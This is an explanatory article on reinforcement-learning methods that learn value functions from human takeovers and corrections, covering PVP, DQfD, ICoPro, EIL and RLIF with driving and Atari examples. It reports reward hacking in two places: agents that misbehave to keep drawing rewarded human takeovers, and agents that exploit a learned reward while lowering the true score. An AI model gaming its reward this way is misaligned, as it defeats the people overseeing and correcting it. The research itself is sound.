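# Learning surrogate value functions from human actions for reinforcement learning

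## Value functions, takeovers and the idea of a surrogate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving rewards, which are numbers that measure how well a task is going. Many of its methods use a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow in the long run from each available action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

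A surrogate value function also estimates action values, but it is trained on a person's actions, either alongside the reward or in place of it. When a safety driver takes over from a learning car, for example, the surrogate learns to give the driver's steering a high value and whatever the car was about to do a low one. Several papers call this a proxy value function. The approach is attractive because people can often show the right behaviour in tasks where nobody can write down a good reward. Its weak point is the assumption that a person's steering is a sound measure of value.

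### States, actions and values

The usual formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a possibly random rule for the next state, a reward for each state and action, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Suppose a car is on a two-lane, one-way road with a van parked ahead in the right lane. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) trained driving policies on a similar road, with a stationary car roughly every 30 metres. Their policy received the car's position, heading and speed, and its distances to the lane edges and the nearest obstacle in each lane. Here, these inputs are the state. The action is a steering angle and a speed, and a policy is any rule that turns states into actions.

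The return is the discounted sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. Q(s,a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting according to the policy afterwards. If the agent always acts as well as possible afterwards, Q obeys the Bellman equation, here without the average over random next states:

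Q(s,a) = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there.

To apply the equation, suppose the car makes only three decisions, at 45, 30 and 15 metres from the van, and gets a reward of 1 for passing it. All values start at zero. On the first successful drive, the car holds its lane twice, steers left at 15 metres and collects the reward, so Q(15 m, steer left) becomes 1. The values for the two earlier decisions stay at zero because their updates used values that were still zero. On the second drive, Q(30 m, hold lane) becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the third, Q(45 m, hold lane) becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) works through the same arithmetic on a small grid. This backward spread of values from each state to the one before it is called propagation, and surrogate methods depend heavily on it.

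A real car meets far too many states for a table, so a neural network, the critic, estimates Q instead. Training shrinks the temporal-difference (TD) loss:

TD loss = ( Q(s,a) − [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q⁻(s′,a′) ] )²

The expression in square brackets is the target, and Q⁻ is the target network, an older copy of the critic. Without this copy, every update to the critic would also move the target, which Murphy describes as a network "chasing its own tail". *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes the early remedy of copying the critic's parameters at regular intervals and freezing the copy in between. Later methods blend a small fraction of the new parameters into the copy at each update.

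*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) compares target networks that update quickly and slowly on a simulated hopping robot. Both led to similar value estimates when the policy was fixed, but the fast targets made the estimates very inaccurate when the policy was learning from the critic at the same time. A critic that trains live while a person supervises a changing policy is in the second, harder situation.

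### Four actions, or a steering wheel

Choosing the highest-valued action is easy when the car can only hold its lane, steer left, steer right or brake. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the state as input and outputs a value for every action in a single pass. The agent takes the action with the highest value, apart from occasional random moves for exploration. The games in the paper had between 4 and 18 actions.

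A steering angle is a real number, so a network cannot have a separate output for every possible angle. Picking the best angle would require a global maximisation at every step (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). A second network, the actor, avoids this search by outputting an action directly. Training adjusts the actor's parameters to raise the critic's value for that action.

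TD3, the algorithm of Fujimoto and colleagues, is a widely used version that guards against overestimation in three ways. It trains two critics and uses the smaller of their two values in the target, updates the actor once for every two critic updates, and adds a little noise to the action in the target so that a narrow spike in the value estimate has less effect. Overestimation is a problem because the actor is trained towards actions with high estimated values, even when those estimates are wrong, and the errors then feed into the next round of targets. A surrogate carries the same risk because the actor will optimize it everywhere, including in regions where no person ever supplied a correction.

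DQN and TD3 are both off-policy, meaning that they can learn from steps another driver produced, which is why the training data can include human driving. The training program stores steps in a replay buffer and draws random batches from it.

### What a takeover records

A takeover, or intervention, is a period in which a person overrides the agent and acts in its place. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes takeovers from setups in which the algorithm queries an expert for labels or the robot requests help. In Kelly and colleagues' real test car, the expert took control by turning the wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. They deliberately gave the expert uninterrupted control. An older method, DAgger, makes a weighted random choice at each step between sending the expert's action or the learner's to the vehicle, and they argued that people feel this as lag in the controls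 and change how they drive.

Suppose that at 15 metres the agent proposes to hold its lane, and the person turns the wheel left. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, store four items for such a step:

| Item | In the example |
|---|---|
| State | 15 m behind the van, right lane |
| Replaced action (what the agent proposed) | hold lane |
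| Human action (what the person did) | steer left |
| Next state | alongside the van, left lane |

The agent keeps proposing actions while the person drives, so every step of the takeover produces a record. In the robot experiments in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025), a step lasted 0.2 seconds, so a three-second takeover would produce fifteen records.

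The recorded next state is the result of the human's action, so nobody observes what the replaced action would have led to. Because the car did not hold its lane, the data contain no crash or near miss. The car might have hit the van, or the agent might have swerved one step later with room to spare. The only evidence against holding the lane is the driver's decision to step in, which was based on a prediction. Checking that prediction would mean deliberately repeating a possibly dangerous action on a real road.

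The TD loss for a state and action needs the next state. When a human takes over, the agent's proposed action is never executed, so it has no next state and no TD target. Anything the critic learns about that action must come from another source.

The replaced action is not always at fault. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that people tend to take over after progress has stalled or dropped, more than in response to one bad action. Later in the same takeover, the agent may propose good actions that the person overrides only because they are still in control.

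### Copying, rewarding, valuing

The simplest use of a human action is to copy it. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to output the person's action in each recorded state, typically by minimising the squared distance between the policy's action and the person's. HG-DAgger repeats this over several rounds of driving and adds only the steps where the human had control to the data. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents Intervention Weighted Regression, which also clones the agent's own steps but samples human and agent steps in equal numbers so that rare corrections still influence training.

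Keeping the agent's steps improved performance in tests. On a simulated coffee-machine task with three operators, Intervention Weighted Regression reached 87.5% success, compared with 69.6% for HG-DAgger.

Cloning human actions needs no reward or critic. It directly teaches the agent to steer left at a given point, but it cannot teach the agent not to hold the lane. Cloning pulls the policy towards the human action and ignores what the agent had proposed, so it penalises errors of the same size equally, whether the car ends up in the next lane or hits the back of the van. Intervention Weighted Regression even clones the actions that led to the takeover. Cloning also treats each step separately, so small errors carry the car into states that no demonstration covers, where it makes further errors. DAgger addresses this by having an expert label the states the learner visits, but Mandlekar and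 colleagues point out that a 30-second robot task at 20 steps a second would need 600 labels per attempt.

Another option is to turn the takeover into a reward and use ordinary reinforcement learning. The obvious scheme gives +1 to the human action and −1 to the replaced one, but the −1 can't be assigned because a reward belongs to a step that happened, and the replaced action was never executed. When Peng, Mo and colleagues tried using only the +1 in a preliminary experiment, the policy learned nothing useful however much the humans helped. They attribute this to the agent maximising the reward by misbehaving, so that the person keeps taking control. With γ = 0.9, a takeover of 25 steps at +1 each is worth about 9.3 at its start, while a car that passes the van unaided receives no reward.

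Giving takeovers a negative reward helps. RLIF, as *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes it, does this at the start of a takeover, so it doesn't need to assume that the person's correction was nearly optimal. The penalty can discourage a policy from getting into situations where people step in, but it gives no direct credit to the correction itself, such as steering left.

The remaining option is to set the value directly. Training pushes the critic's output for steering left at 15 metres towards a high number, such as +1, and its output for holding the lane there towards a low one, such as −1. These numbers are value labels. Fitting them requires no next state, so training can assign a low value to the replaced action. DQN switches to steering left at 15 metres as soon as that action has the higher value, and TD3's actor moves towards actions with higher critic values.

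Value labels are crude, though. A scraped mirror and a fatal collision both get −1. Braking might have been better than either recorded action, but it gets no label. Peng, Mo and colleagues acknowledge that the labels do not estimate any actual return, and their method assumes that the person always demonstrates the desired action. Kelly and colleagues also note that the expert has information the policy lacks. If the driver swerved for something the sensors missed, the labeled state contains nothing to justify the label.

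The options also combine. Peng, Liu and Zhou train a critic on value labels and add a cloning term to the actor's loss.

### The two-part loss

Methods that set values from human actions mostly share one general form:

critic loss = human-action loss + w · TD loss

The human-action loss applies wherever a person acted. It may pull values towards fixed labels or, as a margin loss, only require the human action's value to exceed those of other actions by some amount. The TD loss applies to every recorded step, including the long stretches in which the agent drove and nobody took over. The weight w balances the two losses; Peng, Mo and colleagues add them directly, so w = 1.

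Some methods keep the task's reward r in the TD loss. Reward-free methods drop r, so the target becomes γ · max over a′ of Q⁻(s′,a′). A critic that outputs zero everywhere minimises this loss perfectly, so all information about the task has to come from the human-action loss. Used alone, however, the human-action loss trains the critic only on states where a person acted, and the values in other states depend on how the network generalises.

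Together, the label and the TD loss give values to positions along the road. If the label gives steering left at 15 metres a value of 1, and the agent has driven from 45 to 30 to 15 metres many times, the TD loss pulls the value of holding the lane towards 0.9 at 30 metres and 0.81 at 45 metres. These are the same figures as in the earlier example, but they now come from the label instead of the reward. A value of 0.81 at 45 metres therefore means, roughly, that the car is two steps from a place where a person has shown what to do, and is no longer a prediction of reward.

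Unlike the high label, the low label of −1 for holding the lane at 15 metres does not propagate to earlier states in DQN, because DQN's target uses the maximum value over actions. TD3's target instead uses the value of the action its actor proposes, so a low value does propagate to earlier states for as long as the actor still proposes the bad action.

The TD loss also uses the steps where the human did not take over, without imitating the agent's driving. Those steps show how one state leads to the next, which is useful even when the driving was mediocre.

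### Why leave the reward out

Writing a reward for the van example is hard. The reward should go up with progress and down with collisions, hard braking, passing too close and sitting behind the van forever, and somebody has to choose how much each of these counts. Agents are good at finding behaviour that scores well under such a formula but that no one wanted. On a physical robot, there may be no instrument that measures the reward, and trial and error means real collisions. Peng, Mo and colleagues argue that a reward is only a means of getting the behaviour people prefer, and that people's own behaviour is more direct evidence of what they prefer.

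They also tried adding the reward back. Success fell from 86% to 76% in the MetaDrive driving simulator and from 73% to 47% in CARLA, another simulator. They suggest that the simulators' rewards may not match what people prefer. The versions with reward appear to be single runs, so this is weak evidence that reward does harm, though it is better evidence that these tasks did not need it.

"Reward-free" means only that the agent's data contained no rewards. The people in these studies knew the goal of the task and how the researchers computed the success rate, so their actions still gave the agent information about the task.

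A value function learned without reward has no independent check on the human's actions. *Physical AI* notes that where outcomes can be verified, learning from reward allows improvement beyond what costly expert actions provide. If a driver habitually swerves when braking would be better, a critic trained with a reward can learn to score braking higher. A reward-free critic has no outcomes by which to judge the driver's choice, so the swerve keeps its label of +1.

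## Ranking the human action above the others in DQfD and ICoPro

A critic can learn from a person's actions while still using the task's reward to check them. One way is to use a margin loss, which uses the human action only to rank the action values. The reward then determines whether those values are near 0.6 or near 60.

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) added this margin loss to a deep Q-network and called the result DQfD. It was designed for systems such as data centres, where logs of an earlier controller exist but an accurate simulator doesn't, so the agent has to perform tolerably from its first live step. A person does the task beforehand, rather than taking over while the agent acts, and the agent learns from the recorded states, actions and rewards before it acts for itself.

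### Actions nobody tried

A recording shows one action for each state. Suppose a person drives past the parked van ten times and steers left at 15 metres every time. The TD loss can fit the value of steering left, because the recording contains the reward and the next state. The person never held the lane or braked at 15 metres, so the critic's outputs for those two actions are arbitrary.

Arbitrary values do harm mainly because the TD target takes the maximum over actions, which carries them back to earlier decisions. If the critic outputs 3 for holding the lane at 15 metres, the target for the previous decision, at 30 metres, becomes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and the one before that becomes 2.43. An agent in live training would eventually hold its lane, hit the van and correct the value, but an agent that trains only on the recording never gets that correction, so the error spreads through the whole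 critic.

The margin loss holds the untried actions down:

margin loss = max over a of [ Q(s,a) + m(a) ] − Q(s,a_H)

Here a_H is the human action, and m(a) is zero for the human action and a fixed positive margin for every other action. Hester and colleagues set the margin to 0.8. The loss can't fall below zero because the maximum is taken over all actions, including the human one.

### One update with three actions

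In this example, the margin is 0.05 and a person steered left at 15 metres. The values are in a table instead of a network to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Action | Value before | Before, plus margin | Value after | After, plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold lane | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Steer left (human) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brake | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Before the update, holding the lane has the largest entry with the margin added, 0.65, so the loss is 0.65 − 0.56 = 0.09. A gradient step raises the value of steering left and lowers the value of holding the lane by the same amount, here 0.05. Steering left then has the largest entry, 0.61, so the loss is 0.61 − 0.61 = 0. The gap between the two values is now 0.06, and more training on this record would not change them. The same would be true if the gap were 6.

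Braking was also too close to the human action at the start (0.58 against 0.56), but the update didn't lower it because the maximum selects only the action that violates the margin most. Correcting one action at a time can be slow when there are 18 or more. A stricter variant averages the penalty over every action inside the margin, so it would have lowered braking too. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes this variant and reports that it did considerably better than DQfD on many block-building tasks with rare rewards.

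If all three values were higher by 100, the loss would be the same. The loss also needs no record of what the agent had proposed, since it lowers the value of whichever action comes too close to the human action's value. But it ranks braking below steering left even though nobody has compared the two. If braking would have been just as good, the critic learns a difference that doesn't exist.

### DQfD's training and its Atari results

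The margin loss compares actions within one state and does not constrain how values change from one state to the next, so DQfD combines it with two TD losses and a small penalty on large network weights. One TD loss covers a single step. The other sums ten recorded rewards before using a value estimate, which carries value back ten states in one update. The agent starts to act after 750,000 updates on the recording alone. The recording stays in the replay buffer permanently. The margin loss applies only to the recording, so the agent's own steps train the critic through reward alone.

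Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games with 18 possible actions at each step. A person played each game three to twelve times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. During the first million steps of live play, DQfD scored higher than a comparable network without demonstrations on 41 games, and that network needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the person's best attempt on 14 games, while pure imitation of the same recordings scored below the person on all 42. When the team removed the margin loss on two games, the agent's scores started much lower and improved more slowly.

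DQfD scored 4,739.6 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 40,908.2 on Private Eye, two games where rewards are rare. Both scores were records at the time, but other agents have since caught up, so DQfD's fast start now matters more than its final scores. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) lists 5,107.9 and 40,468.4 for its agent Wayfarer, though Rainbow, a DQN with several improvements, still gets 0 and 100.

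DQfD relies on the demonstrated actions being good. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2018) replaced 30% of them with the actions a trained critic rated worst, and DQfD's performance dropped sharply, although less than behaviour cloning's did.

Robot researchers still use the loss. *Continuous Control with Coarse-to-fine Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides each continuous action into coarse, then finer intervals, and applies a margin at every level. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor of that method on a simulated humanoid doing household tasks. Robot models pretrained on images and language and then fine-tuned on demonstrations had the highest average over nine tasks. Programs written by coding agents also beat every method that combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning.

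### ICoPro: corrections to what the agent already did

Hester and colleagues could use the game's score as the reward. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, assume that the reward is only roughly right and that the person also makes mistakes. Their algorithm, ICoPro, learns from both the reward and the person's corrective actions. They use "proxy reward" to mean a rough reward that a designer can write quickly, such as −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, which is different from a proxy value function.

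In ICoPro, a human labeller watches short clips of the agent's behaviour instead of controlling it. The clips are 25 steps long in Atari and 10 in a driving task. The labeller can pick a step and name the action the agent should have taken, or make no correction if the clip looks fine. This is less demanding than supervising the agent live, and the labellers in the study didn't have to play the games first.

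In ICoPro, the agent executes its own action and the human only suggests another, whereas in a takeover only the human's action is executed. If the human suggests "steer left" after the car has held its lane, the TD loss has a next state for holding the lane but none for steering left. Only the margin loss can train the critic on the correction until the agent tries it.

ICoPro repeats three phases 100 to 400 times, depending on the task. In the first phase, the agent acts for a number of steps (5,000 in most of the Atari games), and the labeller corrects at most one step in each of a few clips.

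In the second phase, fine-tuning, the critic trains on all corrections collected so far, using only the margin loss with a margin of 0.05, until its highest-valued action matches the labeller's in 98% of the corrected states.

The third phase, propagation, brings the reward in:

propagation loss = one-step TD loss + n-step TD loss + 0.5 · margin loss on corrections + 0.5 · margin loss on pseudo-labels

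The target network starts this phase as a copy of the fine-tuned critic, so the TD targets already reflect the corrections. The n-step loss, with n = 20 in most games, propagates their effect to earlier states faster. Jiang and colleagues concede that this loss has no proper theoretical basis here, because the n steps contain actions that the agent might no longer choose.

In the three-action example, little of the correction travels backwards in this way. The update raised the highest value at 15 metres only from 0.60 to 0.61, so the target at 30 metres hardly changes. A margin affects the ranking of actions more than the estimated value of the state. Most of the benefit should come later, when the agent follows the new ranking, steers left and collects whatever reward lies on the other side of the van.

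### Pseudo-labels

Corrections cover at most 1% of the agent's steps. For the remaining states, ICoPro uses the action that the target network ranks highest as a pseudo-label and applies the same margin loss to it as to a real label.

Suppose nobody corrected the car at 18 metres, but after fine-tuning the critic's value for steering left is also the highest there, by 0.01. One noisy TD update could reverse that ranking. The pseudo-label widens the gap to 0.05, which makes a reversal less likely. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for the technique. It uses many states that no labeller will ever see, and it keeps the critic close to the policy it had at the end of fine-tuning, much as trust-region methods limit how far a policy can move in one update.

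A pseudo-label contains no new information about the task, though. If the critic is wrong at 18 metres, the extra margin makes the mistake harder to correct. ICoPro limits this problem by copying the critic into the target network after each pass through the data, so the pseudo-labels can improve along with the critic.

### What the Atari experiments measured

Most of the labellers in the experiments were Rainbow agents already trained on the task, rather than people. In each clip, the agent corrected the step where it estimated, from its own value function, that a correction would gain the most. People don't have such estimates, so the agents probably chose more useful steps to correct than a person would.

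The table gives average game scores with the larger of two correction budgets, which was 2,000 corrections for Boxing, 16,000 for Hero and 8,000 for the other games. The agents had 500,000 steps in Boxing and two million in the other games. "HG-DAgger" here means ICoPro without its propagation phase. PVP is the value-label method of Peng, Mo and colleagues.

| Training signal | Boxing | Seaquest | Frostbite | Hero | Ms. Pac-Man |
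|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated labeller's own score | 66 | 1,072 | 5,648 | 26,866 | 3,540 |
| Reward only (Rainbow) | 2 | 707 | 2,766 | 19,414 | 1,774 |
| Corrections only (HG-DAgger) | 25 | 790 | 3,207 | 13,259 | 3,052 |
| Value labels, no reward (PVP) | 8 | 636 | 1,535 | 8,503 | 1,686 |
| Reward and margin loss (DQfD) | 42 | 1,155 | 4,176 | 17,814 | 2,734 |
| The same, with fine-tuning | 48 | 1,214 | 3,874 | 17,805 | 2,580 |
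| The same, with pseudo-labels | 52 | 1,234 | 4,713 | 8,398 | 2,634 |
| The same, with both (ICoPro) | 62 | 1,275 | 4,818 | 23,344 | 3,188 |

ICoPro scores highest of the trained agents in all five games, and in most of them it beats both reward alone and corrections alone by a wide margin. Jiang and colleagues say it matched its labellers in every game in their main comparison except Hero. Their standard is loose, because an average within one standard deviation of the labeller's counts as a match. In Battle Zone, for example, they count 20,030 as a match for 24,485.

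The ablations are most informative in Hero. Pseudo-labels without fine-tuning cut the score from 17,814 to 8,398, and fine-tuning without pseudo-labels made no difference, but using both raised it to 23,344. This fits the worry about entrenched mistakes, since copying the target network's choices helps once they agree with the labeller but can do real damage before then. Other results are less clear-cut. With only 2,000 corrections in Battle Zone, the version without fine-tuning scored 21,253 and full ICoPro scored 19,969. With 8,000 corrections in Hero, ICoPro scored 17,863, which was less than Rainbow got from the reward alone.

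The PVP row needs some caution because Peng, Mo and colleagues designed PVP for live takeovers, and here it had to learn from isolated corrections to less than 1% of the steps. Jiang and colleagues blame its poor performance on its fixed targets of +1 and −1, which clash with the scale of the reward. That may explain the results of the version they trained with rewards, but they trained the version in the table without any. An adaptation of RLIF, which gives a reward of −1 to corrected steps and 0 to the others, learned nothing from corrections this sparse.

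A larger problem with treating these results as a test of imperfect rewards is that the simulated labellers had trained on the same simplified score as the agents, only for longer (ten million steps in Boxing, against ICoPro's 500,000). This score keeps only the sign of each reward, so in Hero rescuing a miner (1,000 points) counts the same as shooting a creature (50 points). The corrections and the reward therefore favoured the same goal. The Atari results are good evidence that a few thousand corrections speed up learning, but they provide little evidence about whether corrections can help an agent overcome a reward that favours the wrong goal.

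### When the reward or the labeller is wrong

The driving task is a better test of a misleading reward. A car chooses among five actions on a busy five-lane road, and the simulated labeller had trained on a reward that favoured speed and lane changes and penalised crashes. ICoPro learned from that reward or from one of four cruder ones, two of which only penalised crashes. With 1,500 corrections over 150,000 steps, it reliably approached the labeller's driving under the different rewards, whereas Rainbow was unstable and often settled on worse driving. DQfD's losses did about as well as ICoPro's on crashes and distance, so the margin loss and the reward seem to account for most of the performance on this simpler task.

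In a smaller study, people supplied the corrections, giving fewer than 500 labels per task. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the agent received reward for shooting fish but not for rescuing divers, while the labellers' instructions mentioned both. The trained agent rescued 3.2 divers per game, compared with 1.9 for the simulated labeller and 2.1 for an agent that cloned the same human labels. This is the clearest evidence that corrections can add a goal that the reward leaves out.

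ICoPro's driving result is less impressive. The labellers had instructions to go as fast as possible without crashing, and the reward was −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The car learned from the corrections to drive fast, but the crash penalty didn't make it careful enough. It averaged a speed of 29, close to the maximum of 30, and crashed in 22% of its drives. Cloning the same labels gave a slower car that crashed in 41%, but the simulated labeller, at an average speed of 24, crashed in only 10%.

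To test bad corrections, Jiang and colleagues replaced some of a simulated labeller's actions with random ones. ICoPro performed well when fewer than a quarter of the actions were random. When half were random, it still did significantly better than a labeller acting that randomly. Random errors are easier to handle than consistent ones, however, because they partly cancel out. Weak labellers, who misjudge both where to step in and what to do, are closer to a real person with bad habits. In Pong, a labeller that lost by around 15 points still produced an agent that won by more than 10, but more corrections from bad labellers sometimes made the agent worse.

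ICoPro can recover from a wrong correction because the agent tries the bad action after fine-tuning ranks it highest. The TD loss can then use the observed next state and reward. This recovery depends entirely on the reward being correct at that point.

### Where the reward still decides

The margin loss pushes the value of the human action above the others, but the TD loss can outweigh it. In the example of the car at 15 metres, the agent may by now have tried both holding the lane and steering left. If the reward is poor, it might produce TD targets of 1.0 for holding the lane and 0.3 for steering left, even though the labeller chose steering left. With ICoPro's weight of 0.5 on the margin loss, and with each term sampled equally often in training, the combined loss is lowest when holding the lane has a value of 0.75 and steering left 0.55. The car therefore holds its lane despite the label.

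Halving every reward leaves the favoured behaviour unchanged but lowers the targets to 0.5 for holding the lane and 0.15 for steering left. The loss is then lowest at 0.30 and 0.35 respectively, so the labeller's action now ranks higher. The margin loss pulls with the same force however large the disagreement is, while the pull of a squared TD loss grows with the distance from its target. With these weights, a correction can overturn a difference of up to 0.5 between the targets. ICoPro favours the labeller more than this example does, because every update samples as many corrections as ordinary steps and fine-tuning restores the labeller's order in each round, but the scale of the reward still affects which action ranks higher.

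*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used DQfD's losses with a reward that a network had learned from people's choices between pairs of clips. These choices show which clip is better but leave the scale of the reward arbitrary, so the team rescaled it every 100,000 steps to a standard deviation of 0.05, which they chose by trial and error. They describe deep reinforcement learning as very sensitive to this setting.

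They also trained new agents on a frozen reward network. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, these agents found behaviour that earned high predicted reward but lowered the true score. A margin loss on demonstrations offers little protection against this, because it applies only in states the demonstrator visited, and the agent can find loopholes in other states. ICoPro offers more protection because its labeller sees the agent's current behaviour and can correct a loophole once it appears in a clip.

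Jiang and colleagues expect the two signals to correct each other's errors because the reward and the labeller are probably wrong in different situations. They don't yet have a theory of when that holds. It seems plausible when the labeller's errors come from tiredness and the reward's from a carelessly chosen bonus for speed. It is less plausible when the same person writes the reward and labels the clips. A designer who never thought about cyclists will leave them out of the reward formula, and may well approve a clip in which the car passes a cyclist too closely.

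## Treating the takeover itself as the signal in EIL and RLIF

An ICoPro labeller can stop a clip at the step that went wrong, but a driver who grabs the wheel marks only the moment they decided to intervene, which may be several steps after the mistake. EIL and RLIF, two older methods that later papers often use as baselines, try to learn from that moment.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) in *Learning from Interventions* (2020). Their longer journal version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), adds an experiment with an inconsistent expert. EIL turns takeovers into constraints on the value function. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead turns them into a penalty and uses ordinary reinforcement learning for the rest.

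### EIL's three constraints

EIL assumes that the driver has in mind a set of states and actions that are good enough. While the car stays inside that set, the driver doesn't intervene, even if they would have driven differently. As soon as the car leaves the set, they take over and bring it back. Steps without a takeover are therefore evidence too, since they suggest that the driver considered the car's state and action good enough.

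Suppose the car makes five decisions, at 75, 60, 45, 30 and 15 metres from the van. It holds its lane at the first four. At 15 metres it proposes to hold its lane again, and the driver takes over and steers left. EIL sorts the steps of such a run into groups and constrains Q in each:

| Group | Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated: the agent's earlier steps | Q(s,a) ≥ B | max(0, B − Q(s,a)) |
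| Bad: the agent's last steps before the takeover | Q(s,a) < B | max(0, Q(s,a) − B) |
| Human: the steps of the takeover | Q(s,a_H) > Q(s,a) for every other a | sum over a of max(0, Q(s,a) − Q(s,a_H)) |

Spencer and colleagues write Q as a cost, so their inequalities point the other way. The threshold B separates acceptable from bad, and they set it to 0. The full loss is:

EIL loss = tolerated penalty + bad penalty + λ · human penalty

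They used λ = 1 on their robot car.

The human penalty resembles DQfD's margin loss, but with a margin of zero and a sum over all actions. Unlike DQfD, EIL has no TD loss, so nothing ties the value of holding the lane at 30 metres to the values at 15 metres. Blame and credit therefore don't propagate, which Peng, Liu and Zhou list as a weakness.

### How many earlier steps count as bad

Without propagation, someone has to choose in advance how far back from the takeover to label actions as bad. EIL sets this with a parameter, α_L, the fraction of the agent's run before the takeover that counts as bad. If that fraction covers two of the four steps in the example, holding the lane counts as bad at 45 and 30 metres but fine at 75 and 60 metres.

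On the robot car, Spencer and colleagues chose α_L so that the last 15 steps before a takeover counted as bad. The car's planner looked 15 steps ahead, about three metres, so when the car got into trouble, the planner had usually been planning a path into it for about that long. The planning horizon mattered more than the driver's reaction time, which was much shorter, but that could differ on another robot.

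A window that is too long causes harmless driving to be labelled as bad. One that is too short is arguably worse, because the bad steps it misses are grouped with the tolerated ones, and training raises their values. Spencer and colleagues report that poor settings degrade performance smoothly towards that of HG-DAgger, which copies only the human's steps. Peng, Liu and Zhou still criticise the method for needing careful tuning.

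A companion parameter, α_E, can also mark the first part of the human's recovery as bad, since even a skilled correction can begin in a terrible state. The constraints are compatible because every action in that state falls below B, and the human's is the least bad of them. With a skilled driver, α_E = 0 worked fine.

### What the guarantee covers

EIL runs in rounds. The car drives, the new steps join the old ones, and training refits Q to all of them. After N rounds, at least one of the N fitted functions satisfies:

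expected loss on its own driving ≤ best average loss in hindsight + average regret

The best loss in hindsight is the lowest loss a single fixed Q could have achieved over all the rounds. The regret is how much worse the sequence of fitted functions did, and it shrinks at roughly 1/N if the losses are strongly convex. The bound is useful because it covers the states the car reaches through its own driving, where behaviour cloning tends to fail.

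The same theorem holds with only the tolerated and bad penalties, so a stop button would be enough. With only the human penalty, it guarantees only that the policy copies recoveries well. Spencer and colleagues give a small counterexample to HG-DAgger, in which one turn always leads to a state where the expert steps in. A policy can take this turn every time and then copy the recovery perfectly, just as a car could always drive right up to the van and then swerve as the expert would. Such a policy has no imitation error, but the expert has to intervene on every run.

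The bound requires convex losses, so it applies when Q is linear but not when Q is a neural network. It also limits the loss rather than the number of takeovers. The penalties as written have no margin, so a Q that equals B everywhere has zero loss even though it ranks no action above any other. A positive margin, like the one in DQfD, would rule this out.

### The robot car

The test vehicle was a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. Its Q was a weighted sum of four features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, plus a constant, so EIL learned only five numbers. One person supervised the car around a sharp right turn. Each method started from the same very bad weights and one full demonstration.

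| Method | Human steps before collision-free driving | Total steps | Jerkiness of final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | not reached in 1,680 | not reached in 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger stopped crashing sooner, with fewer human steps and half the total driving, but EIL drove more smoothly. HG-DAgger's data was largely sharp recoveries, and its car learned to weave, while EIL's data also included the calm stretches where the driver didn't intervene. The experiment was small, with one corner and one driver, but the result fits the idea that not intervening carries information.

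In simulation, EIL was also more sample-efficient than the other methods. Spencer and colleagues varied how readily the simulated expert stepped in. A strict expert kept the car from making instructive mistakes and had to do much more of the driving, while a lax one gave too little feedback to learn from. In a separate racing game, the expert gave very different scores to states that looked alike. There, EIL and HG-DAgger learned fastest at first but then plateaued.

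### RLIF's penalty

Luo and colleagues start with the example of a driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. This is a poor behavior for the car to copy, since it should have avoided the situation.

RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the agent's last step before a takeover and 0 to every other step, including the human's. An off-policy algorithm then trains on everything in the replay buffer. Luo and colleagues used RLPD, an actor-critic method designed to mix old recordings with live data, but RLIF doesn't require it. Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), from 2022, also penalizes takeovers and assigns a value to the human action.

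The table shows both methods applied to the example, with a two-step window for EIL and γ = 0.9 for RLIF. The RLIF values assume that the actor would still hold its lane up to the takeover and that the critic predicts no further penalty afterwards.

| Distance | Action carried out | EIL | RLIF reward | RLIF value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 m | hold lane | at least B | 0 | −0.73 |
| 60 m | hold lane | at least B | 0 | −0.81 |
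| 45 m | hold lane | below B | 0 | −0.90 |
| 30 m | hold lane | below B | −1 | −1.00 |
| 15 m | steer left (human) | above all other actions | 0 | 0 |

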